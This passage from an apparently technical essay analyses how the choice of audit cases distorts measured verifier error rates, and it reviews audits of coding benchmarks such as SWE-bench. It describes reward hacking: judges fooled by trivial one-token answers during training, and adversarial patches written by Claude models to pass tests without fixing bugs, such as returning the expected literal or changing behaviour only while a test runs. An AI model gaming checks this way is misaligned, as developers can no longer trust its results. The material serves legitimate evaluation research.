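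The off-by-one test mentioned earlier is the clearest case of a result that depends on the test set. The cascade was the one verifier that accepted any of these answers:

| Correct answer | Off-by-one answers tested | Accepted by the cascade |
|---|---|---|
| Below 10 | 20 | 0 |
| 10 to 99 | 134 | 0 |
| 100 to 999 | 560 | 0 |
| 1,000 to 9,999 | 367 | 0 |
| 10,000 to 99,999 | 131 | 131 |
| 100,000 or more | 75 | 75 |
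| Total | 1,287 | 206 (16.0%) |

The 16.0% reflects only the share of large answers, so the same verifier would have scored 33% with equal numbers of tests in the six rows. Xin gives a 95% confidence interval of 14.1% to 18.1%, but that interval shows only how much the share of large answers might vary in another set drawn the same way. The verifier's own behaviour does not vary in this way. A random audit could easily have missed the fault, because finding it would require a model to miss a large answer by a tiny amount.

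Xin also shows why a missing verdict must not count as a correct rejection. The cascade failed to return a verdict on 12.7% of the rewritten correct answers and was right about all the others. It returned no verdicts for sets or unreduced fractions. If an auditor gave it wrong answers in those forms and scored each crash as a rejection, the cascade's false positive rate would appear to be zero, even though it had judged none of them. Xin reports such rates as not applicable and gives the verifier's coverage, the share of inputs on which it returned a verdict.

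Ray encountered the same problem with jsonschema, a tool that checks the format of structured data. It failed to parse any of 80 faulty tool calls, so it accepted none of them and appeared to have a perfect score.

A crash on a correct output may do the same harm as a rejection, since a training system will often give no reward in either case. Xin therefore calculates error rates both over all inputs and over only those that received a verdict.

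### Trivial outputs that fool model judges

*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a weakness that a random sample of ordinary outputs would almost certainly have missed. During one training run, the model stopped solving problems and began to answer with short, generic phrases. The judge kept accepting these answers, even though it had the correct answers to compare them with.

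Zhao and colleagues then tested a range of judges on ten responses with no real content, some of them only punctuation. On questions from many subjects, the false positive rate averaged 66% for Llama-3-70B, 10% for GPT-4o and about 1% for OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 4. These averages also depend on which responses the researchers chose. GPT-4o accepted one of the ten 29% of the time and two others 0.3%.

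Before training, such outputs may be so rare that the judge's errors on them hardly affect its overall error rate, but training can make them common. According to Gupta and Joshi, about 94% of the outputs ended up as the same short phrase in one run with a vulnerable judge. This is the best reason to include adversarial cases in an audit, even when they almost never occur yet.

Zhao and colleagues retrained two judges on 20,000 examples of empty opening sentences, which brought the false positive rate on all ten responses close to zero. Later work in Gupta and Joshi's survey suggests this kind of repair is incomplete. In one study, retraining a judge on phrases known to fool it cut the average number of false positives per training run from 655 to 42. A new search then found other phrases that the retrained judges accepted 9% to 31% of the time. An audit that only replayed the old phrases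 would have missed them.

### Benchmarks with a hard subset

Some verifier benchmarks publish separate standard and hard sets, which shows how much the selection of cases changes the scores. In *VerifyBench*, Yan, Jiang and colleagues (2025) built a standard set of 2,000 responses to reasoning problems, with one correct and one wrong for each problem. For VerifyBench-Hard, they generated about 1.45 million responses, had five language models judge them, and looked for cases where two judges disagreed with the other three. After human labelling, 1,000 responses remained, 291 correct and 709 wrong.

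| Verifier | Helped select the hard cases | Accuracy, standard | Accuracy, hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | No | 95.9% | 87.9% |
| Qwen3-32B | Yes | 95.8% | 71.8% |
| GPT-4o | No | 93.2% | 72.6% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Yes | 83.3% | 54.7% |
| math-verify | No | 67.0% | 76.0% |
| Rejecting everything | No | 50.0% | 70.9% |

The last row, calculated from the numbers of correct and wrong responses, shows that GPT-4o scored less than two points higher on the hard set than a verifier that rejects everything. It also helps explain why math-verify was the only verifier in the table to score higher on the hard cases, since a strict matcher benefits when most responses are wrong. If math-verify had a recall of 45% and a false positive rate of 11% on both sets, it would get almost exactly these two scores without being any better at judging hard cases.

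The five models that helped to select the hard cases were bound to score low on them, so it is unfair to compare them with GPT-4o or gpt-oss-120b on this set. The five had split three to two on every case, which meant that at most 60% of those verdicts could be right. Their published average accuracy is 60.6%, slightly above that limit, presumably because some verdicts changed when the models judged the cases again.

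Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried to avoid this circularity in *Conditional Accuracy Profiles*. They tested seven judges on choosing the better of two answers, and most scored above 90% under most conditions on the full set. One hard subset contained 245 items that at least one judge had got wrong. A second subset contained 139 items selected without using the judges' errors. Gemini 2.5 Pro, itself one of the seven judges, reworked both answers in each of these items to make the choice harder.

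On the subset selected from the judges' errors, Claude Haiku 4.5 was 11 points better than Claude Sonnet 4.5 at noticing when an answer left out an important qualification. On the independently built subset, Sonnet was 3 points better, though that subset had only 30 relevant items. Li and colleagues accept that the original gap did not replicate. The broader finding that the best judge overall can be weak at spotting omissions did replicate, so it deserves more confidence.

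In VerifierBench, language models write the verifiers, and the hard cases include both valid and invalid solutions. Its 4,993 cases consist of 222 reference solutions, 1,344 valid variants, 2,629 ordinary errors and 798 attacks on the verifier. The best of the 19 models in the main comparison, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, wrote verifiers that accepted 67.4% of the valid solutions, rejected 94.6% of the invalid ones and accepted 7.4% of the attacks. All 19 models were better at rejecting invalid solutions than at accepting valid ones, the opposite of what Jain and colleagues found for model judges.

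On tasks that involve checking the state of a software environment, the verifiers written by GPT-5.6 Sol, another OpenAI model, accepted no attacks but also accepted only 23% of the valid solutions. An audit made up only of attacks would have missed this weakness. Across the nine models they examined, Yin and colleagues traced most wrongful rejections to verifiers that rejected every case. Such a verifier has a false positive rate of zero on any set of attacks, so an audit must include correct outputs to show that it is useless.

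## How does enrichment change the measured error rates?

Adding hard cases to an audit changes a verifier's measured error rates without changing the verifier. Which rates change, and by how much, depends on how the auditor chose the extra cases.

### A weighted average

Suppose an auditor has sorted all the outputs of the target distribution into strata. Stratum k contains W_k wrong outputs, and the verifier accepts a share f_k of them, so it makes f_k × W_k false positives there. Adding these up and dividing by W, the total number of wrong outputs, gives:

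overall false positive rate = Σ f_k · (W_k / W)

The overall rate is therefore an average of the strata's rates, weighted by each stratum's share of the wrong outputs. Recall and precision are also weighted averages, but recall is weighted by shares of the correct outputs and precision by shares of the accepted outputs.

Enrichment replaces the weights W_k / W with the strata's shares in the audit set. This doesn't change the measured false positive rate if the shares match the weights or if the verifier has the same false positive rate in every stratum. Otherwise, the measured rate can fall anywhere between the lowest and highest stratum rates, depending on the mix.

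Error rates often differ a lot between strata. According to Gupta and Joshi, rule-based answer matchers have an average recall of 86% to 93% on mathematics but only 35% to 58% on general science questions. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) examined programs that 17 models wrote for HumanEval, a set of programming problems, with the original tests as the verifier and a much larger set of tests as the source of gold labels. The false positive rate was 1.5% for programs by Vicuna-7B, a weak model, and 31% for programs by GPT-4o. An audit with equal numbers of wrong programs from these two models would report about 16%, which is far from the rate for either model. A stratum can also be a mixture itself, like the off-by-one answers for which Xin found rates of 0% and 100% on either side of a threshold.

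### One verifier, three audits

Suppose a model has produced 100,000 outputs, most of them ordinary, some borderline, and a few that resemble known exploits.

| Stratum | Correct outputs | Wrong outputs | Recall | False positive rate | Correct outputs accepted | Wrong outputs accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 50,000 | 40,000 | 98% | 1% | 49,000 | 400 |
| Borderline | 4,000 | 5,000 | 80% | 20% | 3,200 | 1,000 |
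| Exploit-like | 100 | 900 | 90% | 80% | 90 | 720 |
| All | 54,100 | 45,900 | 96.7% | 4.6% | 52,290 | 2,120 |

Precision is 52,290 out of 54,410 accepted outputs, or 96.1%.

Suppose an auditor labels 300 random outputs from each stratum and pools the 900 results. On average, the audit set contains 330 correct outputs, of which the verifier accepts 297, and 570 wrong ones, of which it accepts about 251. The pooled recall is 90%, the false positive rate is 44% and the precision is 54%.

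| Stratum | False positive rate | Share of wrong outputs, target distribution | Share of wrong outputs, pooled audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1% | 87.1% | 23.4% |
| Borderline | 20% | 10.9% | 29.2% |
| Exploit-like | 80% | 2.0% | 47.4% |
| Weighted average | | 4.6% | 44.0% |

Exploit-like outputs account for 38 of the 44 percentage points. A developer who mistook 44% for the everyday rate would expect the verifier to accept about 20,000 of the 45,900 wrong outputs, but it accepts 2,120. Recall changes much less because it ranges only from 80% to 98% across the strata.

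The auditor's mistake is to pool the strata as if they were equally common. The rates within each stratum are right on average, and those for exploit-like outputs are much more precise than a random sample of 900 would give, because such a sample would contain only about eight wrong outputs of that kind.

Another easy mistake is to weight each stratum's false positive rate by its share of all outputs instead of its share of wrong outputs. Ordinary, borderline and exploit-like outputs make up 90%, 9% and 1% of all outputs, and weighting by those shares gives a false positive rate of 3.5%. The correct rate is 4.6%, because the borderline and exploit-like strata contain a larger share of the wrong outputs than of all outputs.

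An audit of ordinary outputs alone is wrong in the other direction. It would find a recall of 98%, a false positive rate of 1% and a precision of 99.2%. Ordinary outputs are nine tenths of the total, but the other tenth contains 1,720 of the 2,120 false positives, or 81%, and the audit would miss all of them. An auditor can cause this unintentionally by discarding outputs that the annotators disagree about or that are badly formatted.

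Even the correct overall error rate can mislead when applied to each problem separately. Iyengar studied a system that used language model judges to choose among 64 answers to each question in GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, and tried to forecast the gain from replacing one judge call with a majority vote of nine. The actual gain was 4.8 percentage points. A forecast from error rates pooled over all questions gave 10.0 points, while one that kept each question's own answers and judge behaviour gave 4.6. The judges' error rates varied with the difficulty of the question, and pooling removed that relationship.

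### Choosing by gold label

An auditor who already has gold labels can choose how many correct and how many wrong outputs to include. If the auditor picks randomly within each label, only the proportion of correct outputs changes, so recall and the false positive rate are still right on average, but precision is not.

If auditors draw 100 correct and 800 wrong outputs at random from the 100,000, the expected recall is still 96.7% and the expected false positive rate is still 4.6%. The verifier accepts about 97 of the correct outputs and 37 of the wrong ones, so precision falls from 96% to 72%.

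In a study described by Kohn and colleagues, investigators compared 63 emergency patients who had a spinal epidural abscess (a pocket of infection beside the spinal cord) with 126 who had spine pain but no abscess. Five of the 63 and one of the 126 had the "classic triad" of fever, spine pain and a neurological deficit. The investigators reported a positive predictive value of 5 out of 6, or 83%. They did not account for having set the proportion of abscesses at one third by choosing two controls for each case. If 1 in 100 such patients had an abscess, the same rates of the triad in each group would give a positive predictive value of about 9%.

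A sample can have balanced labels without being random within each label. Zhou and colleagues tested their judges on eight responses per problem from each model, with four correct and four wrong where possible. This balances the labels but changes the mix of problems within each one. If a model solves an easy problem in 60 of 64 attempts and a hard one in 4 of 64, the easy problem supplies 94% of the correct responses before balancing and half of them afterward. A judge with 95% recall on the easy problem and 70% on the hard one would have 93% recall over all the correct responses, but 82.5% over the balanced set. The design suits its purpose of comparing judges and kinds of problem, but its averages do not describe how judges perform on the model's natural output.

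### Choosing by verdict

Auditors can easily get verifier verdicts but are usually short of gold labels, so a natural approach is to label a set number of accepted outputs and a set number of rejected ones. If they choose outputs at random within each group, precision and the share of rejected outputs that are actually correct will be right on average, but recall and the false positive rate will be distorted.

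Suppose the auditor draws 800 accepted outputs and 100 rejected ones from the 100,000. About 769 of the accepted outputs will be correct and 31 wrong, so precision is still 96.1%. About 4 of the rejected outputs will be correct and 96 wrong. An auditor who calculates the other rates from these counts will get a recall of 99.5% and a false positive rate of 24.5%, more than five times the true rate.

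If accepted outputs are r times as likely as rejected ones to enter the audit, the ratios of true positives to false negatives and of false positives to true negatives both grow by a factor of r. Here r is about 6.7. Oversampling accepted outputs makes recall look better and the false positive rate look worse. Oversampling rejected outputs has the opposite effect.

Medical researchers call this partial verification bias. It arises when patients with a positive test are more likely to get the definitive examination, and the study includes only patients who had that examination. Kohn and colleagues give an extreme example, a study of pain in the lower right abdomen as a sign of appendicitis. All 1,366 children in the study had undergone surgery, because the diagnosis came from the surgeon's findings. The pain was present in 96% of the children with appendicitis and 95% of those without it,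 which would make it worthless as a sign. But children without the pain seldom had surgery, so the study left out most of the cases in which its absence correctly suggested that a child did not have appendicitis.

*An Online Tool for Correcting Performance Measures of Electronic Phenotyping Algorithms* (Bhasin, Bielinski and colleagues, 2024) discusses a closer parallel to a verifier audit. Hospitals use algorithms to search electronic records for patients with a given disease, and researchers check the results by reading some of the charts. In the paper's invented example, an algorithm flags 100 of 1,100 patients, and researchers read 50 flagged and 50 unflagged charts. They find the disease in 49 of the flagged patients and 3 of the unflagged ones, so sensitivity appears to be 49 out of 52, or 94%. But they read half of the flagged charts and only one in twenty of the unflagged ones. Scaled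 up to all 1,100 patients, the counts become 98 flagged and 60 unflagged patients with the disease, so the real sensitivity is 98 out of 158, or 62%.

Specificity hardly changes in that example, but it can be distorted just as much. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* describes an imaginary cancer screening programme in which 75 of 100 people with abnormal scans have a biopsy, but only 40 of 400 people with normal scans do. Among those biopsied, 25 of the 60 people without cancer have abnormal scans, a false alarm rate of 42%. If people who had no biopsy had cancer at the same rate as biopsied people with the same scan result, the false alarm rate among everyone screened would be about 9%.

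Some audits check only responses that received the same verdict from the verifier. In *TinyV*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) studied Prime Verifier, a rule-based answer matcher. A model wrote four responses to each of about 250,000 mathematics problems, and the researchers kept 226,000 responses that Prime Verifier had rejected even though they were in the required format. Two language models agreed that 87,000 of these were correct. A manual review of 200 of the 87,000 found one mistake.

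The resulting 38.5% is the share of rejections that were wrong. The paper's abstract presents it as a share of all model-generated responses, but there were about a million of those, so that share would be nearer 9%. An audit of rejected outputs alone cannot determine the false negative rate, which is the share of correct responses that the verifier rejects. That rate would be about 10% if Prime Verifier had rightly accepted almost all the other responses, and higher if many of them had failed the format check.

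### The counterexample verifiers

In *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers*, Zouak, Boukhalfa and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model to disprove false mathematical statements. They made each statement by removing one condition from a theorem in undergraduate algebra or analysis. The model has to name an object that satisfies the remaining conditions but not the conclusion. For each statement, another language model wrote a short Python program that checks the answer and supplies the reward.

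The team audited these programs on answers its own models had given to test problems. One author, who had graduate training in the relevant areas, judged 177 answers independently of the verifiers.

| | Valid counterexample | Not valid | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted by the verifier | 99 | 2 | 101 |
| Rejected by the verifier | 2 | 74 | 76 |
| Total | 101 | 76 | 177 |

Zouak and colleagues report a "false-accept rate" of 2.0%, which is 2 of the 101 accepted answers, or one minus precision. The false positive rate is 2 of the 76 invalid answers, or 2.6%. The verifier also rejected 2 valid answers, so the audit contains 101 valid answers as well as 101 accepted ones, and the two totals are easy to confuse.

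The gap between 2.0% and 2.6% is much smaller than the sampling error, since two errors in 101 are compatible with a true rate from about 0.5% to 7%. But the two measures can differ much more. If the verifiers had accepted 90% of all answers, and the share of mistakes among acceptances and the share among rejections had each stayed the same, the false positive rate would have been about 15%.

Even 2.6% may not be a fair estimate, depending on how the team sampled the answers. The answers came from four training runs with different random seeds and three training methods, and covered all six branches of mathematics in the dataset. Zouak and colleagues say the sample was split by the verifier's own verdict, but not whether they fixed the group sizes, 101 and 76, in advance. If they did, the audit chose answers by verdict; if they did not, and the sample was random, the false positive rate can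 be read directly from the table.

The paper's other results suggest that accepted answers were overrepresented in the audit. The verifiers accepted 57% of the audited answers. On the full test set, they accepted on average 49%, 46% and 34% of the answers from models trained by the three methods. A random sample with the audit's mix of methods would contain about 80 accepted answers, and would contain 101 or more about once in a thousand tries. This evidence is not conclusive, because the test results use each model's single most likely answer and the audited answers may have been generated differently. If the acceptance rate were 45%, the false positive rate would be about 1.7%, so the selection method matters less here than the small number of errors.

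The definition of a correct answer may matter more. In one of the two rejections counted as mistakes, the statement was still true without the condition, and the model rightly replied that no counterexample existed. That reply deserved a reward, but the annotator was supposed to judge whether the answer was a valid counterexample, and it was not. The annotator also counted several rejections as correct when the mathematics was right and only the Python was wrong. An auditor who cared only about the mathematics would find a lower recall.

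Zouak and colleagues also say that they traced no error to a faulty verifier program. One of the two wrongly accepted answers seems to conflict with this, because it met the other conditions but did not make the conclusion fail, and the program was meant to check that it did.

### Choosing by difficulty

Selecting difficult outputs can shift recall, the false positive rate and precision at the same time, as in the pooled audit of 900 outputs. Selection changes which correct and wrong outputs enter the audit, and usually also the ratio of correct to wrong outputs.

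*Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (Crayton, 2026) compares the same automatic scorer on a hard set and a more representative one, which is rarely done. Six language models answered questions about invented cities, films and scientists under six kinds of prompt. The scorer flagged responses that made unsupported claims about these subjects. A "positive" here is a flagged response, not an accepted one, and recall is the share of responses with unsupported claims that the scorer flagged. Another language model, Mistral Large 3, supplied the reference labels, so they are weaker than human gold labels.

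The representative set contained equal numbers of responses from each model and for each prompt. For the hard set, Crayton oversampled prompts that put pressure on the model and ambiguous responses that the scorer's rules had passed to a language model judge.

| | Representative set (288) | Hard set (550) |
|---|---|---|
| Responses with unsupported claims | 43% | 31% |
| Recall | 97% (120 / 124) | 66% (111 / 169) |
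| False positive rate | 11% (18 / 164) | 14% (52 / 381) |
| Precision | 87% (120 / 138) | 68% (111 / 163) |

The hard cases mainly reduced recall. The false positive rate rose by less than three points, which could easily be chance. Precision fell by 19 points, partly because unsupported claims were less common in the hard set. That alone would have lowered precision to about 80%. The rest of the fall came from lower recall and, to a lesser extent, the higher false positive rate.

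Not all kinds of difficulty affect the same rate. For Zhou and colleagues' model judges, hard problems mainly lowered recall, while stronger models' outputs mainly raised the false positive rate. Recall fell partly because judges tend to solve the problem themselves and compare answers. On the hard problems, 39% of wrongful rejections involved a mistake in the judge's own solution.

Verifiers that compare a score with a threshold may score a stronger model's outputs higher, whether they are right or wrong. Iyengar tested this with 19 reward models, which give each answer a numerical score. With a fixed threshold, 16 of the 19 passed wrong answers from Llama-3.1-70B more often than wrong answers from the smaller Llama-3.1-8B. Only 9 did so when Iyengar set a separate threshold for each Llama model, so that 90% of its correct answers passed. An audit enriched with the larger model's answers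 would therefore tend to overstate both recall and the false positive rate.

Selecting questions by difficulty can amount to selecting them by the verifier's verdicts, if those verdicts are used to measure difficulty. For their training experiments, Xu and colleagues picked 5,000 hard questions that a model had apparently got right in exactly one of four attempts. If Prime Verifier supplied those pass rates, as seems likely, the selection favoured questions on which it had wrongly rejected answers. During training on these questions, false negatives made up about 20% of all responses, compared with roughly 9% in the original collection. The two sets of responses came from different models, so selection may explain only part of the increase.

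### When a ranking can reverse

Developers often run an audit to choose between two verifiers. An enriched set can rank them in the wrong order, but only if each verifier has a lower false positive rate than the other in at least one stratum. Both verifiers' overall rates on the same audit set are averages of their stratum rates with the same weights, so a verifier with the lower rate in every stratum also has the lower rate overall, whatever the mix.

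A second verifier, B, might resist exploits much better than the verifier in the example of 100,000 outputs (A) but make more mistakes on ordinary outputs.

| Wrong outputs accepted | Verifier A | Verifier B |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1% | 5% |
| Borderline | 20% | 20% |
| Exploit-like | 80% | 20% |
| Pooled audit of 900 outputs | 44% | 16% |
| All 100,000 outputs | 4.6% | 6.9% |

B looks far better than A in the enriched audit, but in everyday use it accepts 1,060 more wrong outputs, because it accepts 1,600 more ordinary ones and only 540 fewer exploit-like ones. The two verifiers would accept equally many wrong outputs if there were about 2,670 wrong exploit-like outputs instead of 900. A developer might still prefer B if exploits do more damage than ordinary errors or are likely to become more common.

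Crayton's data show a similar pattern, although they compare one scorer under different prompts rather than two verifiers. The scorer's precision for prompts that appealed to authority ranked fifth of six on the hard set, at 63%, but first on the representative set, at 97%. Each figure rests on only about 30 flagged responses, and Crayton warns that the intervals are too wide to establish that the order depends on the sample.

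Changing only the share of correct outputs, with cases chosen at random within each label, cannot reverse a ranking of verifiers by precision. That ranking depends only on their positive likelihood ratios, which stay the same. A ranking by accuracy can reverse, however. Suppose a lenient verifier has 98% recall and a 10% false positive rate, while a strict one has 85% recall and a 1% false positive rate. The lenient verifier is more accurate when half the outputs are correct (94% to 92%), but the strict one is more accurate when only a tenth are correct (98% to 91%).

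All of this assumes that both verifiers are tested on the same outputs. A verifier with half of A's false positive rate in every stratum would still have a rate of 22% on the enriched audit, which would look much worse than A's 4.6% on a random sample. Using the same outputs is not enough if one verifier's verdicts determined which outputs were selected. On a set containing only outputs that A accepted, A's false positive rate is 100% by construction, and B's can only be equal or lower.

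## What do published audits of selected coding tasks actually show?

Some of the most widely quoted figures on faulty verifiers come from audits of coding benchmarks, which grade models' code with the same kind of test suite that developers use for rewards in training. The headline figures range from under 1% to 66%. Much of that spread comes from differences in what the auditors chose to examine and what they counted.

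### The 138 tasks that o3 kept failing

In SWE-bench, a 2023 benchmark, a model is given a real bug report or feature request from one of 12 open-source Python projects and must write a patch (a change to the code). The patch must pass the tests that came with the human programmer's fix and older tests for features that should still work. The model sees none of these tests. In 2024 OpenAI had three engineers review each of 1,699 tasks and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified, which became a standard measure of coding ability.

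OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified in February 2026. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) gives two reasons: models had seen some of the solutions during training, and many tests rejected correct patches. The evidence for the second reason is an audit of the 138 tasks (27.6% of the benchmark) that OpenAI's o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers independently reviewed each task, and another team checked every problem they raised.

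The auditors found material flaws in 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4%). In 49 of them, the tests were too narrow and required code details that the task description didn't specify. For example, one test file imports a function called `get_annotation`, so a patch that fixes the bug but uses a different function name fails. In another 26, the tests were too broad and checked for features not in the description. One of these tasks describes a single bug in a mathematical function, but its tests come from a fix for three bugs. The other 7 had miscellaneous problems.

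### From 138 tasks to 500

The 82 flawed tasks are 16.4% of the benchmark. If the engineers were right about them, the share for all 500 can't be lower than that. Nobody in this audit examined the other 362 tasks. If every one of those were flawed too, the total would be 444 tasks, or 88.8%. In general, if a share q of the unaudited tasks is flawed:

share of all tasks flawed = (82 + 362q) / 500

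| Share of the 362 unaudited tasks that is flawed (q) | Share of all 500 |
|---|---|
| 0% | 16.4% |
| 5% | 20.0% |
| 20% | 30.9% |
| 59.4% | 59.4% |
| 100% | 88.8% |

The range from 16.4% to 88.8% covers every possible number of flawed tasks among the other 362, so it is not a confidence interval. Engineers could narrow it by checking a small random sample of those tasks, but not by reviewing the same 138 again. If they checked 50 and found 5 flawed, the 95% confidence interval for q, the flawed share of the 362, would be about 4% to 21%. That would put the flawed share of the whole benchmark between roughly 20% and 32%.

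Even without such a sample, q is probably well below 59.4% for the flaws OpenAI mostly found, because o3 solved the other tasks consistently, which it could hardly have done if their tests rejected most correct patches. This argument is weaker if o3 remembered the original fix, including its arbitrary names. OpenAI reports that a later model, GPT-5.2, solved 31 tasks the company had considered almost impossible, and that its reasoning on one of them used knowledge of the project's release notes.

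Some press coverage left out how the audited tasks were selected. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark*, "at least 59.4 percent of the benchmark's tasks are flawed". That would be 297 tasks, more than twice as many as the engineers reviewed. Outsiders cannot easily correct such a figure because, as Ganhotra (2026) points out in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, OpenAI published its findings without the labels for individual tasks.

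### Why failures lead to strict tests

A model is more likely to fail a task if its tests are too strict and less likely if they are too lenient, so when an audit covers only tasks that a model fails, the faulty tests it finds are mostly strict ones. Suppose, as a made-up example, that 100 of a benchmark's 500 tasks have tests that are too strict, 100 have tests that are too lenient, and 300 have sound tests. A model fails to consistently solve 80% of the strict tasks, 10% of the lenient ones and 16% of the sound ones. An audit of those failures would cover 80 strict tasks, 10 lenient ones and 48 sound ones, or 138 in total. It would find strict tests in 58% of them and lenient tests in 7%, although the two faults are equally common in the benchmark.

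The published categories fit this pattern. Narrow and wide tests both reject correct patches, and OpenAI's breakdown has no category for lenient tests, which could account for at most some of the 7 miscellaneous cases. The audit therefore provides evidence about these test suites' false negatives but almost none about their false positive rate.

### SWE-Bench Pro, examined four times

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-Bench Pro, a newer benchmark with longer tasks, but withdrew the recommendation in July 2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks based on their instructions, their tests and models' attempts. Two separate reviews then covered only those 286. In one, investigator agents, with a researcher making the final decision, classed 200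 as broken. In the other, human engineers, with five reviewing each task, classed 249 as broken.

The published percentages, 27.4% and 34.1%, use all 731 tasks as the denominator, so they count the 445 unflagged tasks as sound. They are therefore lower bounds, like the 16.4% for SWE-bench Verified. The "59%" figure is a share of the audited tasks, while the "30%" figure is a share of the whole benchmark, so comparing them misleadingly suggests that the newer benchmark is about half as bad.

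| | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-Bench Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed, as a share of reviewed tasks | 59% | 70% to 87% |
| Flawed, as a share of all tasks (floor) | 16% | 27% to 34% |
| Ceiling, if every unreviewed task is flawed | 89% | 88% to 95% |

SWE-Bench Pro looks worse on either of the first two rows. Even this comparison is rough, because selecting tasks that show signs of a flaw should turn up more flaws per task reviewed than selecting on failure alone. Press coverage was better this time. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* mentions the screening step and the 286 tasks.

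A forum author had meanwhile audited 100 randomly chosen SWE-Bench Pro tasks with help from Anthropic's model Claude, and reported that lenient tests were the most common problem. One task requires that users be able to register without an email address, but its tests always supply one. In OpenAI's review, the agents judged 4.1% of the benchmark to have low-coverage tests, and the engineers 9.4%. Selection may explain part of the disagreement, since OpenAI's filter relied partly on failed attempts. The two audits may also have defined "lenient" differently. A random sample of 100 can estimate such a share for the whole benchmark, but only to within about 10 percentage points.

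In the most thorough review, *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) examined all 731 tasks rather than a selected subset. Twenty-three engineers spent 404 hours on the tasks that automated audits had flagged. The team repaired 391 tasks and discarded 89, or 480 in total (66%), but not all of these tasks were necessarily broken. In 223 cases, the only task-specific change was to grading files, often so that the verifier ran the relevant tests instead of the whole project's. This can prevent a timeout, but a task may need it even if its verifier never misjudged a patch. Another 21 changes or removals addressed no confirmed defect. Excluding both groups leaves 236 tasks (32%), which is close to OpenAI's estimate, although the two sets of tasks may differ.

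The review also shows why an auditor shouldn't assume that unflagged tasks are sound. Dan and colleagues found 141 tasks whose tests required something the instructions did not state, and 94 of these came from a final pass over the whole benchmark, not from the confirmed flags. Flags can also be wrong. The engineers rejected the flag on 45 of the 200 tasks that the last round of automated audits picked out.

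### Attacking the tests

Dan and colleagues put only 34 tasks, under 5%, in their category for insufficient tests. Adversarial search is a more direct way to find lenient tests. Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, used it on 49 SWE-bench Verified tasks, the first 50 in the dataset's order minus one whose reference fix did not pass in Rajan's setup. Rajan did not choose the tasks for difficulty, but they are not a random sample, since all come from two of the dataset's 12 projects, Astropy and Django.

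The attacker, the language model Claude Sonnet 4, received the issue, the tests and the start of the human fix. It proposed up to three patches per task meant to pass the tests without solving the problem. Of the 127 patches that Rajan ran, 25 passed, across 14 tasks. Rajan then compared each passing patch with the human fix by running both on 6 to 12 inputs. On three of the tasks, the only passing patches were copies of the human fix. That left 11 tasks, or 22.4%, whose tests accepted a patch that behaved differently from the human fix. One such patch returned the literal text that the test expected. Another changed its behaviour only when a particular test was running.

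*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026), a study of training on tests with such gaps, quotes an older, higher figure from Rajan's first version, in which 25% to 28.5% of audited tasks accept a wrong solution. The upper end comes from the 14 tasks before the three copies were removed. The lower end matches a small sample from R2E-Gym, a set of training tasks, in which 4 of 16 tasks had a passing exploit. Rajan now reports that result as "2 to 4 of 16" because on two of the tasks every exploit seems to behave the same as the human fix.

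The rate also depends heavily on the attacker, as one would expect of any adversarial search.

| Attacker, on the same 49 tasks | Accepted patch differs from the human fix | Differs on an input that the issue mentions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 22.4% | 8.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 (average of three runs) | 57.8% | 21.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, not shown the human fix | 32.0% | 10.2% |

A patch can differ from the human fix and still be valid, so the last column is the safer measure of wrong patches. All three rows use the same test suites. Over its three runs, Sonnet 5.5 found an accepted patch that differed from the human fix on 35 of the 49 tasks (71%), but on no more than 29 tasks in any single run.

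Rajan's data also support the point that an auditor who selects the tasks that models fail will leave out many of the exploitable ones. Across 134 public submissions to the benchmark, models passed 63.5% of the time on the 28 tasks that Sonnet 5.5 could exploit in its first run, and 25.7% of the time on the other 21. The gap seems to come mostly from which tasks are solvable at all, and slightly from weak tests, but the effect on selection doesn't depend on the cause.

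Rajan attacked a sample of 100 tasks from SWE-Bench Pro V2, the repaired benchmark. The attacker made one attempt without seeing the tests and one with them. It found a wrong patch that passed on 23 tasks, and a passing patch whose correctness was unsettled on another 35. One of the wrong patches added a security option that blocked only the two arguments used in the tests. The earlier review, which relied on reading the tests and studying failed runs, had removed nearly all the tasks it classed as insufficiently tested, so it had evidently missed many gaps.

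### A task that accepts a wrong patch, and a wrong patch that a task accepts

The finding that 23% of tasks accept some wrong patch gives the share of tasks that are exploitable, and one accepted wrong patch is enough to mark a task as exploitable. This differs from the false positive rate, which is the share of wrong patches accepted out of all those that models actually submit.

Suppose models submit 10 wrong patches for each of 100 tasks, and 23 tasks each accept one. Then 23% of tasks accept a wrong patch, but the false positive rate is 23 out of 1,000, or 2.3%. If only a deliberate attacker would write the accepted patches, the false positive rate on ordinary submissions is zero. The false positive rate can also be higher than the share of tasks that accept wrong patches. If 5% of tasks receive half of all the wrong patches and accept all of them, the rate is at least 50%.

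The number of tasks found to have exploitable test suites also grows with the number of attempts per task. If a test suite accepts 2% of an attacker's wrong patches, 50 independent attempts have a 64% chance of exposing it. More attempts would make the estimate of the 2% rate more precise but would not tend to raise it.

Rajan examined 1,344 passing patches from five leading models, covering 103 tasks in DeepSWE, a benchmark made by Datacurve. Rajan judged 12 of the patches, from 8 tasks, to be wrong. The wrong patches therefore made up 0.9% of passing patches but affected 7.8% of tasks. An earlier direct attack on the benchmark had found 9 exploitable tasks out of 112, nearly the same share of tasks. The agreement may be partly luck, because the study of submitted patches left out tasks that had already been fixed or excluded.

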